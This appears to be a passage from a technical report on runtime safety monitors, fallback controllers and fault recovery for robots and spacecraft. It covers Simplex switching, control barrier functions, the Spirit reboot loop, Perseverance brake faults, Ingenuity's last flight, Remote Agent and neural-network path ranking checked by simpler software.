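The monitor has to switch controllers while the fallback can still succeed. At each check, it predicts where the machine could be by the next check if the complex controller stays in control. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from there, the complex controller continues. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

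Suppose the vehicle is heading for a wall at 5 metres per second, and its fallback is to brake at 3 metres per second squared. Braking takes 4.2 metres, and the vehicle covers 0.6 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the fallback if the wall is less than 4.8 metres away. If the wall is 5 metres away, the complex controller may continue. At the next check, the wall is about 4.4 metres away, so the vehicle brakes and stops about 20 centimetres short of it.

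An engineer might instead set the monitor to brake when the wall is less than 4 metres away. The monitor would then not brake at the 4.4-metre check. By the next check, the wall would be 3.75 metres away, and the vehicle would hit it at about 1.6 metres per second even with the brakes fully on.

The monitor must also allow for the worst command the complex controller could give before the next check. If the controller could accelerate the vehicle at 2 metres per second squared, the switching distance would rise from 4.8 to 5.2 metres.

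American F-16 fighters have had a system of this kind since 2014. Its software continually predicts whether rolling upright and pulling up would still clear the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to do this, the software takes control and performs the manoeuvre. The designers made it wait that long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would turn off a system that kept interrupting them.

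Choosing the fallback is harder for many field robots. Engineers can verify a program that turns a vehicle around under an ice shelf and still be wrong about the current it will meet on the way back.

### Slowing down gradually

A Simplex monitor lets the complex controller run unchanged until the last safe moment, then replaces it. With a control barrier function, software instead adjusts each command so that the robot slows down as it approaches a limit.

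Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. They then allow only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The robot may use up its safety margin, but the less margin it has left, the more slowly it may do so. At the edge, where h is zero, no allowed command can reduce h any further. For h to be a control barrier function, there must be at least one allowed command in every safe state.

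For example, suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle. If it is d metres away and moving towards the obstacle at speed v, engineers can set h = d − 1. The margin then shrinks at speed v. With α = 0.5 per second, the rule becomes

v ≤ 0.5(d − 1)

| Distance from the obstacle | Highest allowed speed |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.1 m/s |
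| 1 m | 0 |

If the planner commands 0.8 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres, the software passes the command on unchanged. At 2 metres, it reduces the speed to 0.5 metres per second. When a robot can also steer, the software usually selects the allowed command closest to the planner's, so a slight turn may be enough to avoid slowing down.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the commands. A robot moving at 1 metre per second, 3 metres from the obstacle, has to slow at 0.5 metres per second squared to stay within the speed limit. If loose gravel limits its braking to 0.2 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop and ends up half a metre from the obstacle. Engineers then have to include the robot's speed and braking ability in h, or choose a smaller α.

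A moving obstacle can leave the robot with no allowed command. If a person 3 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the rule requires the robot to back away at 0.5 metres per second. A robot with a wall behind it can't do this, so h is not a valid barrier function for that situation and the proof doesn't apply.

### A separate safety system for nuclear inspection

Engineers at the University of Manchester have built a small example of independent monitoring for robots that inspect nuclear sites. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes their system, which uses a four-wheeled commercial robot, the AgileX Scout Mini. The robot navigates with software from ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used collection of robot software. Nobody has formally verified this navigation software, and it can get the robot's position or path wrong.

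The team added a separate program that stops the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres:

1. A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, scans the surroundings.
2. The safety program finds the shortest distance in the scan. If it is below 5 centimetres, the program sends a stop signal.
3. An intermediate program receives both the stop signal and the navigation software's speed commands. It normally passes the speed commands to the wheels, but after a stop signal it sends a speed of zero instead.
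4. When the stop signals end, it passes on speed commands again.

The team verified two parts of this process. It used a model checker, which explores every possible sequence of steps in a program, to show that whenever the safety program records an obstacle as too close, the program eventually records that the robot has stopped. The team also wrote a simplified version of the intermediate program in Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker, and proved that this version always sets the speed to zero when a stop is requested and otherwise passes the speed command through unchanged.

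These proofs don't show that the robot actually stops. The safety program records a stop as soon as it sends the stop signal, without measuring any motion, so the proofs would still hold if the brakes failed. The robot is also required to stop "immediately", but the proofs show only that the program responds eventually, because the model checker can't handle explicit times.

The deadline for delivering a stop signal matters when the robot has only 5 centimetres in which to stop. If the signal takes a tenth of a second to reach the wheels and the robot then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it can avoid contact only if it is moving slower than about 0.32 metres per second. A faster robot would need more room to stop or a separate speed limit.

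The team tested the system in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory. The robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. In the simulation, the safety program stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software to plan paths further from obstacles. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

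Benjumea and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job. They chose a programmable system because they want later versions to do more, such as guiding the robot back to a door. They have not tested it at a nuclear site, and they consider the design best suited to bounded, structured places with well-defined hazards. They also point out that the robot could stop somewhere hazardous.

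### When the monitor gets bad information

A monitor can apply its rules correctly and still fail if its measurements are wrong. Between sols 188 and 191, the Opportunity rover drove 8.1 metres up and across a slope of 15 to 19 degrees, then 9.4 metres back down. The software's position estimate, based on wheel turns, differed from the visual odometry estimate by 5 metres. A keep-out zone drawn 3.5 metres outside a crater's edge could not have covered an error that large.

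When visual odometry failed on Spirit or Opportunity, the software kept the position estimate based on wheel motion. A brief failure did little harm on firm ground, but on a loose slope the estimate could be least accurate where the rover most needed to know its position.

A distance error has the same effect on a barrier function. If a sensor overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 0.4 metres, a robot following the speed limit above will come within 0.6 metres of the obstacle instead of 1 metre, while its software reports that it has kept to the limit.

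A second system gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the main one. If the navigation software and the monitor each miss one obstacle in 100, both would miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 if their errors were independent. If they share a sensor, its errors could raise that rate to one in 100.

The Manchester robot's navigation software and safety program share a computer, a LiDAR, and a flat scan that software produces from the LiDAR's three-dimensional measurements. If a pipe at an unusual height were missing from that scan, neither program could respond to it. The researchers want a final version to have separate sensors and processors, and say the prototype shares them because resources were limited.

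### Stops that nobody needed

Engineers can make a monitor more sensitive by tightening its limits, but it will then stop the robot more often when nothing is wrong. Software that checks tilt eight times per second makes 115,200 checks over a four-hour drive. If random noise caused a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, about two drives in three would end early.

Engineers often require a reading to stay past its limit for some time before it triggers a stop. If false readings are independent, requiring two in a row reduces needless stops to about one in 87,000 drives. During the delay, a slow rover travels only 4 more millimetres, but the vehicle at 5 metres per second travels another 0.6 metres. For one of Perseverance's motor checks, the current had to stay above 2.5 amps for more than 2 seconds. A wheel can briefly need extra current to climb over a stone, and driving would be impossible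 if the rover stopped for every stone.

False alarms caused by a real sensor weakness are harder to eliminate. Repeated visual odometry failures ended Perseverance's drives on two sols in late 2024, on the 75-metre stretch where the rover found too few features to track. On the second sol, visual odometry failed 21 times in 50 metres.

For the next drive, on sol 1347, operators replaced the normal protection against these failures with a check that required visual odometry to succeed once every 20 metres. Maimone and colleagues explain that the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without moving it forward. The ground had also proved firm on the earlier drives. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres, then recovered when the rover reached ground with more features.

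This was a reasonable exception because the operators replaced the check with a looser one instead of removing it, and based the new limit on what the rover could withstand. The same change would have been much riskier on Summerland Trail, where the soil was loose.

On sol 279, the Perseverance rover's arm stopped while leaving its stowed position because a sideways force passed the limit by 1 newton. The team raised the limit, but the fault returned on sols 1235 and 1289, probably because the rover was tilted and the arm was cold. Engineers then worked out separate limits for stowing and unstowing that still protected the arm's structure. They could allow more force in these movements because they knew exactly what position the arm would be in.

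### Stops that cause damage

Stopping can also harm the robot. When Perseverance's steering motors stalled against rocks, the response to the stall risked damaging their brakes.

The paired brake circuits were again the cause, because a stalled motor's brake couldn't close until the other motor in the pair had stopped. Until then, the tension built up during the stall turned the stalled motor backwards, so the brake closed while the motor was still spinning. Engineers allow each of these motors only five such events during the mission. By sol 1052, one steering motor had had three in 156 sols, whereas Curiosity had recorded three across all its driving and steering motors in 2,531 sols.

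The team stopped driving until it found the cause. It then changed nine settings so that a check on motor current would act before the stall check. The current check keeps the motor under control until the brake has closed. Driving resumed on sol 1066, and later data showed several cases where the old settings would probably have caused another hard stop.

As a side effect of the repair, the current check began stopping the steering motors on easy ground after Summerland Trail, with no sign that the wheels were pushing against anything. Engineers found that the new settings made the software stop tracking a motor's position too soon after releasing it, so it drove the motor poorly the next time. They fixed this by extending the tracking to 120 seconds.

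### Safe now, but unable to finish

A robot can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied this problem with simulated cars on a highway. Each car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its destination on limited fuel. They then introduced faulty commands that could make the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste too much fuel.

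They ran 108 simulations with each type of monitor:

| What the monitor checks | Missions completed | Detection rate for impossible missions | Average number of fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Driving safety, using Simplex | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Driving safety, using a collision-avoidance program | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Whether the mission is on track now | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
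| Whether driving will stay safe and the mission possible | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The two driving-safety monitors scored zero, as expected, because neither had any information about checkpoints or fuel. The monitor that checked the mission's current state detected many of the problems, but the robot completed no more missions with it than with no monitor, because it often intervened after the mission was already in serious trouble.

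Predicting further ahead helped up to a point. With the best monitor, the cars completed 52 to 54 percent of their missions when it predicted one or two steps ahead, 72 percent with four steps, and 73 percent with eight. Predicting further ahead can also make a monitor reject good commands. In tests without faults, the four-step version rejected 8 percent of acceptable commands, compared with 1 percent for the one-step version.

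Better detection would not have prevented most of the remaining mission failures. In all 30 missions that failed with the best monitor, the fallback had taken over but could not recover them. It mainly slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which doesn't make up for a missed checkpoint. In 24 of the 30, the car also broke a driving-safety limit, so the fallback did not provide the guarantee that a Simplex design depends on.

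A field robot can run into the same problem by stopping too often. The vehicle under an ice shelf, for example, has a 24-hour battery and keeps a fifth of its charge, or 4.8 hours, in reserve. If its monitor makes it hover for an hour each time a sonar reading is doubtful, and hovering uses as much power as travelling, five pauses will use up the reserve and leave the vehicle unable to get home, even though each pause seemed safe at the time. The monitor therefore has to check before every pause that enough energy will remain for the return.

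## Handling faults and getting back to work

When a check stops a robot, the robot leaves its task unfinished. If a Perseverance drive has run out of time, the rover needs only a new plan. If a motor has stalled or the computer has restarted, someone usually has to find out why before the robot moves again.

### From the alarm to the next command

Engineers call this work fault detection, isolation and recovery. It has six steps:

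1. Detect the fault, usually because a measurement passes a limit or an expected signal doesn't arrive.
2. Isolate it by narrowing the trouble down to one part and no longer relying on that part.
3. Put the robot in a safe state.
4. Diagnose the cause.
5. Recover by repairing the part, working around it or changing a setting.
6. Resume the task.

Perseverance's arm went through these steps after it stopped mid-motion on sol 521. The force sensor near the end of the arm had measured 93 newtons more than the weight of the tools would produce. Such a reading normally means that the arm has hit something, but pictures showed it well clear of the rover and the ground.

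Verma and colleagues trace the reading to three causes. The tools and the sensor differed in temperature by 40 degrees Celsius, which put a real load on the sensor through the hardware around it. The sensor's readings had also drifted since its calibration on Earth in 2019 and were off by 50 newtons four sols before the fault. Finally, the sensor was at minus 75 degrees, 15 degrees below the range its calibration covered.

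The team recalibrated the sensor by using it to weigh the tools, whose weight on Mars was known, at three temperatures. The rover received the new calibration on sol 883, but it had already ground a patch of rock on sol 562. The team could resume work before this permanent repair because it knew the arm was sound and the sensor was reading too high.

A fault can also waste the rest of the day's energy if the rover keeps preparing for work it can no longer do. On sols 942 and 947, checks on position sensors interrupted Perseverance's attempts to collect a rock sample. Each time, the onboard planner cancelled the activities that depended on the sample and the heating for them, saving about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's capacity. In the next weekend plan, the rover finished the sample on its third attempt and also drove more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate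 that reaching the same point without the planner would have taken three more planning cycles.

### Barring a suspect device

If software detects a fault in a device, it can set a flag that stops all other programs from using that device. Spacecraft engineers call such a device "marked sick". The flag has to be in memory that keeps its contents without power, or a restart would erase it. If there is a spare, the software switches to it. Otherwise, the robot does without the device until people send a command to clear the flag.

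Engineers don't usually let the software clear a fault flag after a successful test, because many faults come and go. A cracked wire may conduct when it is warm and fail when it is cold. If each attempt to use a damaged motor had a 5 percent chance of destroying it, 20 automatic retries would have a 64 percent chance of destroying it. But without automatic clearing, a false alarm can keep a healthy device out of use for a planning cycle or longer.

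The main antenna on the rover Spirit had a similar restriction. After an unexpected restart, the software lost its record of where the antenna was pointing, and operators had to command a calibration before the rover could aim it again. If a radio session came up before the calibration, the software cancelled it and switched to a slower link through an antenna that didn't need aiming.

### Safe mode

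*AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) explains that a spacecraft in safe mode switches off whatever it doesn't need and keeps in contact with Earth. A rover also stops its wheels and arm, keeps its electronics warm, charges its battery and listens for commands at a slow, fixed rate.

After a serious fault, the rover Spirit transmitted at 10 bits per second. A rate this slow lets a weak signal get through even if the rover can't aim an antenna at Earth, but a 1,000-byte status report takes more than 13 minutes to send.

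A Mars rover usually stops and waits after a fault because it loses little by waiting, and the delay gives people on Earth time to compare its data with design documents and try repairs on a test rover. In 2009, Spirit's computer restarted unexpectedly several times and sometimes failed to save data. According to JPL's *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events*, Spirit's temperature and power were stable in an autonomous mode that kept the rover healthy, so the team could investigate cautiously.

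But safe mode is partly software, and it works only if the computer can start properly, communicate and switch itself off at night. Five years earlier, Spirit had lost all three abilities at once.

### Spirit's reboot loop

On 21 January 2004, Spirit's 18th sol on Mars, a morning radio session ended 14 minutes early. The operators blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. Over the rest of the day, the rover answered some commands with a short radio tone but sent no data.

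In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson describe how the team narrowed down the cause. A badly aimed antenna could explain the missed sessions with Earth, but sessions with orbiters also failed, and those used an antenna that didn't need aiming. On sol 20 the rover finally sent readings, which showed that its computer had restarted many times. The computer loaded a different copy of its software at each restart, so a damaged copy was unlikely to be the cause. Spirit sent live measurements but no stored ones, which pointed to the flash memory where it kept its files.

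The underlying error was in a commercial program that managed those files. It kept in the computer's working memory a record of every file, and it did not remove the record when the rover deleted the file. The memory it needed therefore depended on the largest number of files each folder had ever held. Spirit still had folders full of files from its flight to Mars.

Two wrong settings made this error dangerous. One let the file program take working memory without limit, 256 kilobytes at a time. The computer normally had a little over 4 megabytes free, enough for about 16 such requests. When memory ran out, the other setting caused the task that had requested the file operation to freeze, when the operation should have failed with an error message.

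A health monitor found the frozen task and restarted the computer, as its designers intended. At startup, the file program rebuilt all its records from flash memory and used up the working memory again. The next attempt to create a file froze another task and caused another restart. In Rayl (2004), Reeves explains that a restart often clears a fault completely, but here each restart began with the same files. Loading the other copy of the software didn't help, because both copies had the same error. By the time engineers regained control, the rover had restarted more than 130 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*.

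The frozen task also held a lock that other programs needed to use the files. The shutdown program waited indefinitely for that lock, so Spirit stayed awake at night and drained its battery. On sol 20 the team ordered a shutdown, then 50 minutes later requested a tone to check whether it had worked. The tone arrived, which meant the rover was still awake. Early the next morning, a separate circuit disconnected the battery to save its remaining charge.

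The designers did leave time between restarts for people to act. The software waited 15 minutes before the first restart, 15 before the second and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. A 30-minute radio session started at a random time would have had about a one-in-three chance of finishing before the next restart.

On sol 21 the team repeatedly sent a command that the rover's hardware could process without its software. The command set a marker that kept the software from using the flash files the next time it started, a state engineers called "crippled mode". The software instead created a small, empty file system in working memory, and the restarts stopped. The team then ordered a shutdown and twice requested a tone. This time the rover didn't answer, which meant it was asleep.

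Switching off the power erased the marker, so the team had to send the command again every morning. On sol 27 the team deleted the old flight files, and the rover started normally. On sol 32 they erased the flash memory in small pieces and checked after each one that both copies of the software were intact. The rover resumed science the next sol, 15 sols after the fault began.

After a software update in April, the rover removed records of deleted files at startup and entered crippled mode by itself after repeated restarts. The shutdown program waited only a limited time for the files, and a hardware timer could cut the power if shutdown still failed. Operators began to monitor free memory and would stop all activities if it fell to 800 kilobytes.

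The most obvious repair was a fixed limit on the file program's memory, which Reeves and Neilson call the correct design. The team decided against it because nobody had tested how the program behaved when it reached such a limit, and thorough testing would have delayed the other improvements on a rover with a limited life. This was a sensible choice, since the other changes made the fault less likely and gave the rover a way to recover if it returned.

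Engineers could have found the fault before landing. Data from one rehearsal showed the loss of memory, but reviewing those data was a low priority and nobody noticed it. After a memory fault on sol 200 of Curiosity's mission, the NASA lessons-learned entry *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly* advised future missions to keep a crippled mode and enough hardware commands to recover without the flight software.

### How stopping a motor damaged its brake

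Spirit's health monitor made things worse by restarting the computer over and over. Perseverance's response to a stalled steering motor also did harm, because the brake closed while the motor was still turning backwards. This can damage the brake and the motor and leave debris inside.

Perseverance often turns on the spot. To do this, each corner wheel must steer through about 90 degrees in total, and a buried rock can block a wheel partway. When a motor stalled, the software tried to stop it by dynamic braking, in which the motor acts as a generator and resists its own rotation.

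Dynamic braking resists motion only while the motor is turning, so it can slow a motor but can't hold it still. The stalled motor's brake didn't engage until the other motor on the same circuit had stopped, so dynamic braking couldn't keep the stalled motor from springing back.

Perseverance had 41 brakes to Curiosity's 54 but only half as many brake circuits, so its brakes shared circuits. Hard stops on sols 897, 929, 1047 and 1052 left the right rear steering motor with only two of its five permitted events. At that rate, the remaining two would have lasted about 104 sols, and the rover still had 72 percent of its expected driving left.

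The team stopped driving after sol 1052. Two days into the halt, JPL laid off 570 people, and the group that looks after the rover's mechanisms lost a quarter of its core staff. The remaining staff spent up to four times as much time on the rover as before and sent the new settings on sols 1063 and 1065.

The motor current check stops a motor more gently, keeping it under control until its brake has closed. To make this check act before the stall check, the team shortened the time the current had to stay high to trigger it. They also raised the current limit so that the check would mainly catch motors about to stall.

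On later drives, the current check stopped motors when they met the kind of resistance that had caused the earlier hard stops. Nobody can be sure how many brakes would have closed too early under the old settings, but these stops are good evidence that the change worked.

These settings didn't help with brakes that closed too late. The team dealt with that problem separately on sol 1213 by having the software hold each motor 140 milliseconds longer. Verma and colleagues advise designers of future missions not to assume that brakes on a shared circuit will behave like brakes on separate circuits.

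### Ingenuity's last flight

A helicopter can't stop in the air and wait for instructions, so Ingenuity had to handle every in-flight fault itself. It estimated its motion from sensors that measured acceleration and rotation, and corrected the estimate with pictures of the ground taken 30 times per second.

During its sixth flight, in May 2021, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity lost one picture, and every later picture had the wrong time attached. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how the software kept correcting errors that didn't exist, which made the helicopter rock back and forth by more than 20 degrees. If the times were off by one picture, a helicopter flying at 4 metres per second would seem about 13 centimetres out of place at each correction.

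Ingenuity still landed within about 5 metres of its target because engineers had designed its controls to tolerate large timing errors. The software also did not use the camera during the last part of every descent, so the helicopter stopped rocking before it touched down.

Ingenuity's flights ended because it lacked ground features to track. Its designers had planned for five flights over flat, pebbly ground, but by the end of 2023 it had reached a region of smooth sand ripples. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand the helicopter had yet crossed. On the next flight, trouble with visual navigation triggered an emergency landing. SpaceNews reports that the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was designed for, but with no visible damage. It therefore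 had 25 times the sideways kinetic energy it was designed to absorb.

Operators planned Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, as a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was. It climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation software could no longer find enough features to track, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

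Without the camera, small errors grow quickly. In Mars's gravity, a 1-degree error in the software's estimate of the helicopter's tilt would put its estimate of sideways acceleration off by about 0.065 metres per second squared. After 12 seconds, the speed error would be about 0.8 metres per second, already above the design limit for landing. Flying 100 metres to rougher ground at 4 metres per second would take 25 seconds, and the error would reach 1.6 metres per second. Landing quickly was therefore reasonable, but it meant landing on a sloping ripple.

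Engineers think Ingenuity most likely hit the slope while moving sideways and tilted so fast that all four blades broke about a third of the way from the tip. They had first suspected that the blades struck the sand. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's former chief pilot, told SpaceNews that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 might instead have broken the blades just before landing. The investigators recommended navigation that can work over featureless ground and more reliable data after a fault.

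Flight 72 also shows why resuming after a fault can be risky. The hop was short and simple, but it was over the kind of ground that had caused the emergency landing. The team could not safely avoid that, because the helicopter could leave the sand only by flying.

### When the robot can't stay where it is

An underwater vehicle beneath ice has more time than a helicopter, but no single response suits every fault.

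| Response | When it can help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a weight and float up | There is open water above | The vehicle is pinned against the ice |
| Hover | The trouble is brief, such as a doubtful sonar reading | It uses energy needed for the return |
| Settle on the sea floor | The floor is firm and within the vehicle's depth limit | The vehicle sticks in mud, or nobody can reach it |
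| Return along the outward route | Propulsion and navigation still work | A current or position error takes it off course |
| Continue to a nearer exit | The way ahead is shorter and already mapped | The map is wrong or the exit has closed |

The right choice can change during the dive. If a slow leak will stop the motors in four hours, a vehicle that makes 1.2 metres per second against the current can travel about 17 kilometres. If open water is within that range, the vehicle should head for it at once. If open water is further away, the best use of the remaining time may be to transmit the most important measurements by sound, if anyone is close enough to receive them.

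The vehicle therefore has to choose its response partly by position. It must not abort and float up once it is under the ice, and an abort command may have trapped Autosub2.

A legged robot may have less than a second to respond to a fault. Many four-legged robots lift two feet at a time when they trot, so they would fall if their joints froze in mid-step. Suppose the robot's centre of mass is half a metre above the ground and 2 centimetres to one side of its supporting feet. If the robot pivots over those feet like an upright pole, the offset grows to 20 centimetres in about 0.7 seconds.

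A better response is to finish the step, put all four feet down and lower the body to the ground. Engineers can program this as a separate, simple routine, but it still needs working motors and enough flat ground. On a staircase, the robot may have to back down or brace itself against a step. If a leg motor has failed, the robot may only be able to control which way it falls, preferably away from people and the edge.

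### Waiting for people or recovering alone

A robot may lose too much by waiting for help, even when waiting is safe. Touma and colleagues consider a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa, which would have a limited battery and could communicate with Earth for only about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit. A fault just after contact ended could leave it without help for about 45 hours.

If a lander's battery lasted 20 days, a 45-hour wait would use about 9 percent of the mission. A Mars rover with 800 sols of work ahead would lose only 0.25 percent by waiting two sols. If a mistaken repair would end either mission, the lander could accept up to a 9 percent chance of one, and the rover no more than 0.25 percent. The lander's figure would be lower if it shut down to save energy while it waited.

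Touma and colleagues built a system for such a lander and tested it with a robot arm at JPL, deliberately introducing faults. The system tries to find the faulty part, then retries, restarts or recalibrates it. The tests took place on Earth, and the team knew what kinds of fault it was introducing.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave software of this kind control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft that was testing new technologies, including this program, called Remote Agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes its main parts. A planner turned goals from Earth into a schedule, an executive issued the commands, and a program called Livingstone diagnosed faults and proposed repairs.

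Livingstone contained a model of each component in each of its possible conditions, such as a switch that was on, off or stuck. It compared the commands the executive had sent with the readings that came back, and looked for a combination of conditions consistent with both. This is called model-based diagnosis.

Suppose the executive switches on a heater but the current reading stays at zero. Either the switch or the current sensor could have failed. If switches fail once in 1,000 uses and sensors once in 200, a failed sensor is five times as likely as a failed switch. But if the heater's temperature doesn't rise either, then of the two, only a failed switch explains both readings. The program doesn't need a separate rule for every combination of readings, but it can consider only the conditions that people included in the models.

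Livingstone's first diagnosis could be wrong even so. A later version, Livingstone2, keeps several possible explanations at once, according to Tech Briefs.

The faults in the experiment were simulated, but Remote Agent's software could not distinguish them from real ones. In one, a camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. Livingstone could not find a repair, so the planner made a new schedule with the camera left on. Other simulated faults included a thruster valve stuck closed. All messages between Remote Agent and the spacecraft went through a separate program, which ground controllers could use to cut off that communication at any time.

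After nearly a day in control, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine when expected. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reported that the part that issued commands had stopped while other parts kept running. The cause was a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other or for a signal that will never come.

A deadlock can result from a very short gap between two steps. One part of a program checks for a message, finds none and prepares to wait. If the message arrives after the check but before the wait begins, that part misses it and waits forever. Programmers prevent this by enclosing both steps in a "critical section", which other parts can't interrupt, but Remote Agent's programmers had left one out.

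Before the flight, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used a model checker on one part of the Remote Agent software and found five timing errors that its developers agreed testing would have missed (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). *Model Checking Programs*, by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, reports that programmers later repeated one of those errors in a closely related part, where it caused the deadlock in flight.

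Testing is a poor way to find such errors because a test reveals one only if the timing happens to hit the gap. The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of its most realistic test systems. If the unlucky timing occurred once in 10,000 exchanges and each test made 100 exchanges, ten tests would have had less than a 10 percent chance of revealing the error.

Remote Agent had met about 70 percent of its test objectives before it stopped. The team prepared a six-hour experiment to cover the rest and ran it successfully a little over two days later, with three more simulated faults. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the team left the error in place because it judged the risk low enough for a short run.

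JPL credited Remote Agent with supplying the clues to its own fault, but people found the cause and decided what to do next. Livingstone, a part of Remote Agent, had models of the spacecraft's components, but the fault was in Remote Agent itself. The experiment showed that software could diagnose and work around a few chosen hardware faults in flight, but that people still had to be able to take control when the software failed.

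### A rover for Phobos

The Japanese space agency's Martian Moons eXploration mission (MMX) includes a small rover for Phobos, the larger moon of Mars. Under the mission plan, the main spacecraft releases the rover about 50 metres above the surface. Gravity there is less than a thousandth of Earth's, so the fall takes about two minutes and ends at roughly 0.75 metres per second. The rover may bounce and come to rest upside down. It then has to turn itself upright with its legs and open its solar panels.

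The rover can't recharge its battery until the panels are open, so it can't wait indefinitely for help if a leg fails to move. A 200 watt-hour battery, for example, would last about 13 hours if the electronics and heaters used 15 watts. Engineers therefore designed software to detect and correct faults in the legs and wheels without help from Earth. Touma and colleagues say they based the design on an exhaustive analysis of possible failures and intended it to keep the rover able to move even during landing and deployment.

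Such an analysis is easier for a leg than for the ground, because a leg has a limited number of motors, sensors and positions, and engineers can test a response to each failure they identify. But the software may not be able to distinguish a jammed motor from a leg caught under a rock, and forcing the leg could free it in one case and break it in the other. No spacecraft has landed on Phobos, so the engineers had to prepare for the choice of whether to force a leg without knowing how firm or rocky the surface would be.

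## Using software and processors that cannot be fully trusted

Engineers can't analyse a neural network one part at a time, as they can the motors in a rover's leg, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned in training. They also can't predict which memory cell in an ordinary phone processor will fail next on Mars. A robot can still make use of both if a simpler component checks their output before the robot acts on it.

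### Proposing and checking

In this pattern, a capable component proposes an action, a position or a target, and a trusted checker accepts or rejects it. The checker must be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. After a rejection, the capable component can propose something else, or the robot can fall back on a safe default such as stopping. A Simplex monitor, by contrast, takes over from a controller that is already running.

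The pattern works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A path planner may have to search more than a thousand candidate paths, while the checker only has to show that one of them is safe.

The quality of the proposals still matters because a checker can make mistakes. If a checker wrongly accepts one dangerous proposal in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it has an almost 10 percent chance of accepting at least one of 100 dangerous proposals.

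Engineers have tried the pattern on Mars and on Earth, with different kinds of checker:

| System | What makes the proposal | What checks it | Where it has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLNav | A neural network ranks paths | ACE, the clearance test in Perseverance's navigation software | Simulation |
| Onboard global localisation | A phone-type processor works out the rover's position | The radiation-hardened main computer | Mars |
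| Drives of December 2025 | Claude, an AI model, drafts waypoints | People and a simulation, then AutoNav during the drive | Mars, for two drives |
| AI Space Cortex | A language model picks places to scoop | Fixed filters and a force probe | A laboratory |

### Ranking paths with a neural network

*MLNav* describes a neural network that improves the order in which Perseverance's ENav software submits candidate paths to ACE. The network uses the height map to predict how likely ACE is to reject the rover at each point, for each of eight headings. ENav can then move paths that are likely to be rejected down the list. ACE must still approve a path before the rover may drive it.

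The researchers generated 1,500 artificial terrains, took eight height maps from each and ran ACE on all 12,000 maps. They trained the network on 9,500 of these, and its output matched ACE's 95.1 percent of the time on the other 2,500.

A 5 percent error rate would be unacceptable in a safety test, but an error in the ranking mostly just slows the search. ENav had 1,694 candidate paths at each step, and each path needed up to 24 checks of 12 milliseconds. Even if the network ranked the only safe path last, ENav would find it after about eight minutes of checking, provided nothing stopped the search early.

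The team then compared the two programs on 1,500 new artificial terrains. They classed a terrain as easy if its slopes were below 15 degrees and rocks covered at most 7 percent of its surface, and as difficult otherwise.

| Result | ENav, easy | MLNav, easy | ENav, difficult | MLNav, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 99.5% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Steps that needed unusually many checks | 5.3% | 2.2% | 20% | 7.1% |
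| Average checks per step, if the search stops at the first safe path | 74 | 39 | 216 | 90 |

The paper's best-known result, a tenfold cut in checks on real Martian terrain, comes from simulated replays of parts of two Perseverance drives. The average number of checks per step fell from 271 to 28 on the terrain of sol 178 and from 284 to 43 on that of sol 122.

Much of this reduction came from removing a minimum number of checks. ENav normally keeps testing until it has made about 275 checks, even if it has already found a safe path, and the researchers removed this minimum for MLNav in the replays. Tests on artificial terrain measured the network's contribution more fairly because they removed the minimum for both programs. In those tests, the network cut the number of checks by a factor of 1.9 on easy ground and 2.4 on difficult ground.

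The paper also reports that MLNav crossed difficult terrain where ENav ran out of time. With the same candidate paths, MLNav's success rate was only 2.6 percentage points higher than ENav's, which the team considers within the margin of error. MLNav's success rate rose to 78.8 percent when it had a more varied set of paths to choose from. But the researchers give no result for ENav with those paths, so the network may account for only part of the improvement.

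No simulated drive broke a safety limit. Every drive that failed either timed out or could not find a path, as one would hope, since the safety test had not changed.

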